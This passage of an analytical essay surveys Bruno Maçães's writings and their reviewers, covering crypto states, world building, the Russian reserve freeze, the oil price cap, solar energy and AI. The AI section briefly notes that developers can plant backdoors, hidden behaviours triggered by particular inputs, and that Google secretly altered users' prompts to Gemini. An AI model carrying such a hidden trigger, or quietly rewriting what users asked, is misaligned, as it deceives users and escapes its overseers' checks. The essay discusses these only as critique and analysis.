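In a chapter of *History Has Begun*, he had already predicted that America would turn to a technological solution. In the interview with The Pull Request, he was puzzled that this had not happened. He still expected some form of surveillance, and suggested that genetic engineering might one day make people immune to viruses. The first American vaccine came into use that December, a technological solution as he had predicted, but mostly not the kind he had expected.

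Paul Krugman reviewed the book alongside one by the historian Adam Tooze in *Covid's Economic Mutations* (The New York Review of Books, March 2022). According to the review's standfirst, both books argued that societies with top-down social control had handled the pandemic best, an argument that "hasn't aged well".

It looked weaker over the following months. Shanghai went into a two-month lockdown that spring, and when China dropped its controls in December, the virus spread through a population in which too few old people were vaccinated. More than a million people probably died. China had kept deaths very low for two years while the United States lost almost a million people. But Taiwan and New Zealand, both democracies, had also kept deaths low, which suggests that top-down rule was not the decisive advantage. This objection weakens Maçães's wider claim about remaking the environment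 less. Solar power is a better example of that claim, since China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and most countries will have to buy them to cut their emissions.

### The move towards technology

Maçães came closest to explaining his interest in technology in *Bruno Maçães History Has Begun*, a September 2020 interview with Mark Tooley, editor of the Christian foreign-policy journal *Providence*. He said that American debates about liberalism had drawn him to Harvard, where many scholars, like others elsewhere, had argued that liberal societies tame religion and make it less serious. Maçães thought one could make the same argument about technology, which liberalism had reduced to a consumer experience of sharing messages, pictures and videos. He considered the matter urgent because China might be better prepared to develop the key technologies, and the regime that commands them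 "usually, not to say always, comes out on top".

He told The Pull Request that *History Has Begun* was in a way a return to his experiences in America in his twenties. He also wondered whether technological progress had slowed since the 1970s because liberalism had become dominant then. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, since the same decades produced the personal computer and the internet, largely in liberal California.

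In these interviews, he explains why he thought technology was political, but not why it became the main subject of his work. That has to be inferred from the order of the texts.

Maçães first clearly turned to technology in "The Crypto State?", which City Journal published in October 2020. In it, he asks whether a new kind of state could replace existing ones. Google had the information and Facebook had the community, but governments could regulate both because they were companies under national law. He therefore expected Libra, Facebook's planned currency, to fail, and it did.

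Bitcoin avoids that problem because no company runs it. Thousands of computers keep the same record of payments, called a blockchain, and anyone changing an old entry would have to redo all the computing work done since. Ethereum, designed by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, also runs programs that carry out agreements automatically. Maçães saw that such programs might take over some of the work of courts and laws.

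These programs still need outside information. In Maçães's example, a bet on the next American president, someone has to tell the program who won. One solution is to ask many independent sources and take the middle answer. He cites a crypto founder who calls the result "definitive truth", but it is only agreement among the sources. A month after Maçães gave this example, a large part of the country disputed who had won the presidential election.

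Force is a bigger obstacle. Buterin had told Maçães that a blockchain can make it hard to seize someone's assets by violence but has no obvious way to use violence itself. Maçães suggested a bargain in which crypto users pay taxes and the state protects them. A program could freeze the tax payments if the government closed the exchanges. This overestimates the users' strength, since governments can also tax wages, land and shops, and most people buy cryptocurrency through companies that governments can locate. China tested this balance of power in 2021 when it banned Bitcoin mining and then all cryptocurrency transactions. The miners moved abroad and the network recovered within months, but Bitcoin did not replace any part of the Chinese state.

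His subjects changed quickly after that. He wrote for City Journal about art and artificial intelligence in August 2021 and about the metaverse, a shared virtual environment for work and leisure, in January 2022. "A War of World-Building" followed on 3 April 2022, less than six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and described powerful states racing to write the rules of a new technological domain. Later that year, Project Syndicate summarised his view of geopolitics as a contest over who shapes the rules everyone else must live by. In December he wrote about microchips.

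Maçães had this idea before the invasion, which probably sharpened it. *History Has Begun* already used the phrase "world building" for American foreign policy, and the 2021 manifesto defined political power as the creation of a detailed virtual world and its rules. Maçães had in effect accepted Owen's objection that the builder of a world has power over the people in it, though nothing suggests that he took the point from Owen's review.

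Maçães presented the idea to people who build such systems at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. In October 2022 he spoke there, in Bogotá, on why only virtual money is real money, and he returned in November 2024 with a keynote on world politics and world building. *Keynote*, the abstract of that talk (Macaes, 2024), describes geopolitics as a contest to create territory rather than, as it once was, to control it. In this contest, great powers build a world for other states to inhabit and keep the ability to change its rules. He calls the end goal "god mode", after the setting in some video games that makes a player invulnerable. In 2020 he had insisted that everyone must be free to leave a virtual world, but the abstract includes no such right for the states inside one.

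## "World Builders" and the work that followed

*World Builders: Technology and the New Geopolitics*, published in February 2025, expands world building, an idea Maçães had presented at the Ethereum conferences, into a general theory of how great powers construct the technological and economic environment in which other states must act. Its publisher, Cambridge University Press (2025), presents the theory as a way to connect the technology wars, the pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and the energy transition.

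### Coding the game

In *Chapter Three* (2025), Maçães goes back to an older geopolitics that was about land. The German geographer Friedrich Ratzel compared a state's borders to the skin of an organism, and in the 1920s Karl Haushofer wanted to tie politics to the soil. Both thought geography set limits that statesmen could study and obey. Technology undermines this view, because an environment that people can remake no longer dictates their choices. A navy that seizes a strait controls a passage that was already there, while a country whose banks run the world's payments controls a system it built and can cut off customers one at a time.

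World building also differs from writing rules for an existing order. A government can break a trade treaty and live with the consequences, but the treaty depends on ports, ships and money already being there. World builders work on things of that kind, which Maçães calls the technological order. He describes it as "deeper and more fundamental than political and economic orders" and thinks people often mistake it for nature. Trevor Shelley, a political theorist who reviewed the book for the University Bookman, complains with some justice that readers have to work out for themselves how this order changes.

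Maçães explains the difference by describing a video game that one power plays and its rival programs. The player has to win each battle, while the programmer can redraw the map or take away the player's ammunition. He called this power "god mode" in his Devcon keynote. His clearest example is the freezing of Russia's central bank reserves in February 2022. Russia had about $300 billion abroad, but only as entries in other institutions' computers, so it could not defend the money by force. Western governments could make the entries unusable, so they did not have to forbid Russia to spend the money.

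Later events fit the metaphor less well. Maçães acknowledges that the rouble became the best-performing currency of 2022, because Russia was still earning far more from its exports than it spent on imports. The governments that had frozen Russia's reserves also had to worry that other countries would move their money elsewhere, which a game's programmer usually does not. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, fearing for their own reserves, lobbied against confiscating Russia's, and in May 2024 the European Union settled for taking only the profits, about €3 billion a year, on the €190 billion held at a Belgian securities depository.

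### Microchips and the pandemic

Maçães starts his account in 2018, with the American campaign against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In *Chapter One* (2025) he traces the campaign to a fear that Chinese companies would gain access to the control panel of the global technological system. Washington then restricted China's access to the most advanced chips. He compares chips to the straits and islands that Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American theorist of sea power, thought a naval power had to hold. He calls them "the gates to the virtual", and only a few countries can make the best ones.

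Maçães uses East Germany to warn states against joining such a race on someone else's terms. Its leader, Erich Honecker, bet on electronics and borrowed from the West to pay for his plans, but Japan and Taiwan made better goods more cheaply. By 1989 servicing the foreign debt took nearly 60% of export earnings. Honecker once presented Mikhail Gorbachev with an advanced chip as an East German achievement, though his intelligence service had acquired it abroad. A state can thus become dependent without losing a battle. But states don't always lose by living in a world that others built, since Japan and Taiwan had joined the same American-led system and grew rich in it.

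In *Empires of the Future* (2025), a review for Law & Liberty, Graham McAleer doubts that states have as much control as the theory requires. He notes that a Javelin anti-tank missile contains 200 chips, and cites a newspaper report that Russia has more Javelins than Ukraine because it picked them up on the battlefield. Controlling chip production therefore doesn't determine who fires the missiles. The objection is weaker against the argument about building, since an army that captures missiles still cannot make new ones.

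Maçães turns next to the pandemic. He reasons that if governments can rearrange an economy to stop a virus, they can rearrange it for other purposes too. He distinguishes this from industrial policy because a world builder changes the background conditions for every industry at once. McAleer replies that compliance was always patchy and that resistance grew with time. He adds that American students disliked online teaching, and that the colleges that let them stay on campus did best.

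Maçães concedes much of this. In *Masters of the Metaverse*, the book's conclusion, he calls the results of remote schooling mixed at best and finds digital work more exhausting than ordinary work. Covid showed that governments can suspend normal life very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that they can build a replacement people will want to stay in.

### Ukraine and the oil price cap

Maçães interprets the war in Ukraine using the political scientist Robert Gilpin's theory that world orders usually change through a great war between the dominant power and its challenger. Nuclear weapons make such a war suicidal, so Maçães asks how an order can still change. In his account, Russia invaded Ukraine under cover of nuclear threats, which it hoped would keep the United States from responding. The United States responded by altering the conditions in which Russia had to fight.

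The United States sent Ukraine Himars, launchers for satellite-guided rockets, after secretly modifying them so that they could not fire into Russia. By late 2023 Russian jamming was making the rockets miss. Ukrainian troops also relied on Starlink, the satellite network owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. In February 2023 SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink for controlling drones. Maçães says it is unclear whether the company or the Biden administration made that decision.

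Shelley also complains that Maçães rarely names the builders and leaves unclear whether they are people or states. This is too strong for most of the Ukraine chapter, where the builder is plainly Washington, acting with its allies, but it is right about Starlink. If a private owner can switch off part of the system during a war, a theory about states has to explain who controls it.

The price cap on Russian oil is the best test of the theory, because Western governments set out to change the terms of a whole market. They could not simply ban the oil, because Russia would have sold it elsewhere if only Europe had stopped buying, and if everyone had stopped, the lost supply would have sent prices soaring and hurt the countries imposing the ban. Brookings (2026) describes the cap as a compromise between keeping Russian crude flowing and limiting Russia's ability to pay for the war.

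The Group of Seven, the European Union and Australia relied largely on maritime insurance to enforce their price cap on Russian oil. A tanker needs cover against spills and collisions, which can cost more than the ship, and a small number of Western insurers dominated the business. From 5 December 2022, Western insurers, shipowners and financiers could handle seaborne Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia would still earn something on each barrel, so it would keep pumping. Refined products had separate caps. Insurers did not normally see the sales contract, so they relied on attestations, which were written statements that the price was within the limit.

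Maçães calls this "a remarkably creative solution" because it targeted the income from the oil without blocking the oil itself. It also gave Russia a strong reason to find other ships. At a market price of $80 a barrel, obeying the cap on a cargo of 700,000 barrels would cost the seller $14 million. Avoiding that loss on a handful of voyages would save enough to buy an old tanker.

Russia turned to a shadow fleet of ageing, poorly insured tankers with obscure owners. Some of the tankers switched off their transponders to hide their movements. According to figures Maçães collects, the share of tankers leaving Russian ports with unknown insurers rose from 19% in the month before the invasion to 45% by March 2023. By that August, three-quarters of Russia's seaborne crude travelled without Western insurance. Traders said Indian buyers were paying close to $80 a barrel. Washington tightened the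 paperwork in December, but the main association of Western insurers warned that this would only drive more business away, and estimated that about 800 tankers had already left its members because of the cap.

Maçães concedes that the price cap could work only while Russia's oil trade stayed inside Western institutions, and that the cap itself gave traders a reason to leave them. Western governments could have threatened sanctions on anyone who bought above $60, as two US senators proposed in September 2022. He thinks they held back partly because the buyers included Indian companies close to their government, which Washington wanted as a partner against China. He concludes that there is a trade-off between maintaining a global system and using it as a weapon.

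Later evidence suggests he was still too generous. *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, a study of prices and 25,399 tanker cargoes from January 2020 to January 2026, found that the cap had not been a binding constraint. The price gap between Russian crude and Brent, the international benchmark, changed most when the war broke out, by about $22 a barrel. Later sanctions announcements had no significant effect on it, so the cap probably didn't cause Russia's discount. Dubrovskiy and Nixey (2025), in *Tightening the oil-price cap to increase the pressure on Russia*, also judged that the cap was failing but wanted governments to fix it. The European Union lowered its cap on crude to $47.60 in the month their paper came out.

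McAleer goes too far in concluding from the failure that much of the world pays little or no attention to state power. The shadow fleet carried oil for a powerful state, and India's government let its refiners buy it. The episode shows that Western governments could not write the rules alone. This counts against the picture of one programmer and many players, but not against the importance of states.

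G. John Ikenberry, the Princeton political scientist who reviewed the book for Foreign Affairs, had already offered an explanation of the trade-off in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that a dominant state makes its order last by binding itself to rules, which gives weaker states less reason to leave. God mode means keeping the power to break those rules. On the evidence of the reserves and the oil cap, Ikenberry's account better explains why other countries started looking for a way out.

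### Energy without fuel

The chapter on 2024 extends the argument to climate change. Unlike stocks of fossil fuel, sunlight and wind are flows that people don't deplete by using them, so once the panels or turbines are paid for, another unit of electricity costs almost nothing. Maçães expects cheap, abundant energy to power an increasingly virtual economy that puts little strain on the planet. He also expects the countries that design the new energy system to gain power over everyone else.

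Giacomo Bruni (2025), reviewing the book for the Journal of Peace Research, admired its breadth but thought its claims about limitless energy, growth without material costs and migration to virtual life lacked sufficient evidence. He is right about energy, because a solar farm still needs land, cables, storage and replacement parts, none of which has a marginal cost of zero.

McAleer objects that the United States was still buying Russian uranium for its power stations, $800 million worth in 2023. This shows how hard it is to leave a rival's system, but uranium is a fuel that a country has to keep buying, so the example supports Maçães's preference for sun and wind. It also points to a difficulty he does not address. Russia could cut off Europe's gas, whereas a Chinese solar panel keeps working after a quarrel with China. The seller therefore has much less power over the buyer, unless it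 can reach the internet-connected equipment that links the panels to the grid.

### AI, the metaverse and alignment

In *Masters of the Metaverse* Maçães adds artificial intelligence to his argument. He thinks of a language model as a set of rules for producing content, because it uses patterns learned from a huge body of text to generate something new, while a search engine only finds existing pages. A metaverse needs such rules too. Rules taken from nature would just give us the physical world again. AI can supply the equivalent of laws of nature for the metaverse, so that it doesn't stop when people stop thinking up events.

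His example is a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers used a language model to run 25 characters in a small virtual town. They could tell one character that she wanted to throw a party, and the characters would spread news, form relationships and coordinate their actions without a script for each step. Maçães concludes that AI is closer to the operating system of a world than to the agent or oracle some people picture.

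Whoever trains the model then has unusual power over the people inside. Developers choose the texts it learns from and can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. In May 2024 China's internet regulator introduced a model trained on Xi Jinping's political doctrine. For reasons like these, Maçães expects AI to bring "a radical increase in the centrality of sovereign power".

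Maçães overstates how few builders there can be. He suggests that effective fine-tuning, the further training that pushes a model towards particular behaviour, may be so expensive that only states and two or three technology giants will be able to afford it. But a Stanford team fine-tuned a small Meta model for less than $600 in March 2023, two years before the book came out. Training the most capable models from scratch is a better example, since that does take enormous resources.

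The reviewer for India's World wondered whether the metaverse was only the latest case of what the anthropologist James C. Scott called "seeing like a state". Scott argued that governments simplify societies to administer them, and that their grand schemes fail when they ignore local knowledge. A fully digital world would be very easy for a government to read, but that would not make the government any better at running it.

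Shelley's most serious charge is that Maçães believes alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, "will really just solve itself" once one of the world builders wins. The book's conclusion only partly supports this reading. Maçães insists there that AI is never neutral and that users may be unable to find the human will behind it, which he calls "the culmination of ideological power". He is warning about whose values a model will serve, and winning a contest between states would not make those values good.

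Shelley is right that something is missing, though. Maçães worries about what developers will make their models do and pays much less attention to whether the models will do it. Yet in his main example, a model did something its developer did not want. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced a female pope and a Native American Founding Father, because Google was secretly adding words such as "diverse" to users' requests. Google paused the feature, but Maçães presents the episode as a hidden will at work. He also writes that a model's patterns come from training and are not in any particular line of code, so they can be almost impossible to detect and remove, which ought to worry developers as much as users.

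On surveillance, Shelley quotes Maçães as saying that metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, targets only a virtual avatar and so arguably leaves the real person alone. In context, Maçães is discussing how Admiral John Poindexter, who ran an American data-mining programme after September 11, might answer the comparison with a totalitarian state. Maçães then says that the system turns against anyone who refuses to live by its rules. But he never properly rebuts the argument, though he could have used the same chapter's example of Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 by their resemblance to known militants and put people on a kill list.

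### Hope or warning

Reviewers disagree about whether Maçães wants this future. Shelley finds "techno-enthusiasm and ironic resignation" in the book and thinks Maçães often promotes what he describes. McAleer thinks Maçães is correcting optimists who expect technology to make individuals freer. The historian William Dalrymple called the book "deeply troubling" in an endorsement on the publisher's page.

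Each reading has support. Maçães looks forward to virtual concerts and to seeing the Venice Biennale without travelling to Venice. He also fears that conspiracy theories will multiply and that people may have to choose between building a rich metaverse and improving the real world. When he says that living through several avatars might make people more tolerant, he adds, "Or so one hopes." Shelley quotes the enthusiastic part of that passage but omits this expression of doubt.

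He seems to like the technology and to distrust whoever will own it. The book leaves the matter open largely because he treats the outcome as unavoidable, so a country can only choose between building a world and living in someone else's. This strengthens Shelley's complaint that he neglects liberty. The right to leave, which is important in his writing on virtualism, is hard to reconcile with worlds that people will be "forced to inhabit".

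### Later views on AI

Maçães was blunter in *AI Is Transforming Geopolitics*, a 2025 podcast from New Lines Magazine. "There are no neutral models," he said, because the people who make them pass on their biases, some deliberately. He expected models to become the infrastructure of society and to bring geopolitical views into it. For instance, he expected factories to be organised around a model's advice. He thought such effects would be visible by 2035.

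The podcast covered DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot had drawn worldwide attention that January. The chatbot declined to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which supports his claim about bias, although users noticed within hours. The subtler influence he predicts would be harder to find, and he offers no example of it yet. DeepSeek also complicates his idea of control because it published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with enough computing power could run a copy or retrain it. A hidden bias might survive in those copies, but the company could no longer change the rules for people using them.

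Maçães told New Lines that the centre of technology might be moving from the West to China after some 500 or 600 years. In *God Mode*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast Hidden Forces, he and the host Demetri Kofinas discussed why the United States had stopped building the order it once championed, and whether it might even destroy that order. American companies were spending heavily on AI at the time, so the claim that the country had stopped building makes more sense for treaties, alliances and trade than for technology.

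### After "World Builders"

*Exit From Our Age of Disorder* (2025) starts from that retreat. The New Lines Institute, a Washington think-tank, published it as one of the first works of a new Ibn Khaldun Institute. Ibn Khaldun was a fourteenth-century North African historian who explained the rise and fall of states by *asabiya*, the solidarity that makes members of a group willing to sacrifice for one another. In his account, a group with strong solidarity conquers, grows rich and starts to quarrel over the wealth, until a more united group replaces it.

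Maçães applies this to the United States, which he thinks can no longer maintain a global order. According to the New Lines Institute's summary, he sees Ukraine as proof that Western economic coercion has limits, and thinks the West's claim to stand for universal principles collapsed in Gaza. He treated the failure of the oil cap as a complication in *World Builders*, but it is now part of his main argument.

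Maçães proposes rules for how orders change, rather than another attempt to make one order permanent. In his view, every country should be free to change and to choose, which restores something like the right of exit he had left out of world building. The proposal also brings back the question of enforcement. A dominant power would have to let other countries leave its system just when it most wanted to stop them, and by his own account such powers regard challenges as moral affronts.

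*In Search of Greater India* (2026) is about another alternative to the liberal order, the civilisation state. Its publisher, Berggruen Press, defines this as a polity that embodies an organised set of ideas about human life and society. Such a state openly stands for one way of life, while a liberal state claims to be compatible with all of them. Maçães uses the Hindu tradition as his example and argues that it has its own coherent answers on religious tolerance, cultural diversity, foreign policy and the economy. He takes the term "Greater India" from the poet Rabindranath Tagore, who used it to argue against narrow nationalism.

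The idea follows from his view of AI, since in both cases he denies that anyone can build something neutral. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a civilisation. India has around 200 million Muslims, and Ayodhya, which he visits for the book, is where a Hindu crowd demolished a sixteenth-century mosque in 1992. A state that expresses a Hindu worldview can tolerate its Muslim citizens, but they may reasonably want more than tolerance.

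The book is also hard to reconcile with *World Builders*, in which Maçães argued that the technological order underlies the political one and that most countries will live in a world made by America or China. If so, an Indian civilisation state that runs on foreign chips and AI models would have much less freedom to live by its own ideas than he promises in *In Search of Greater India*.
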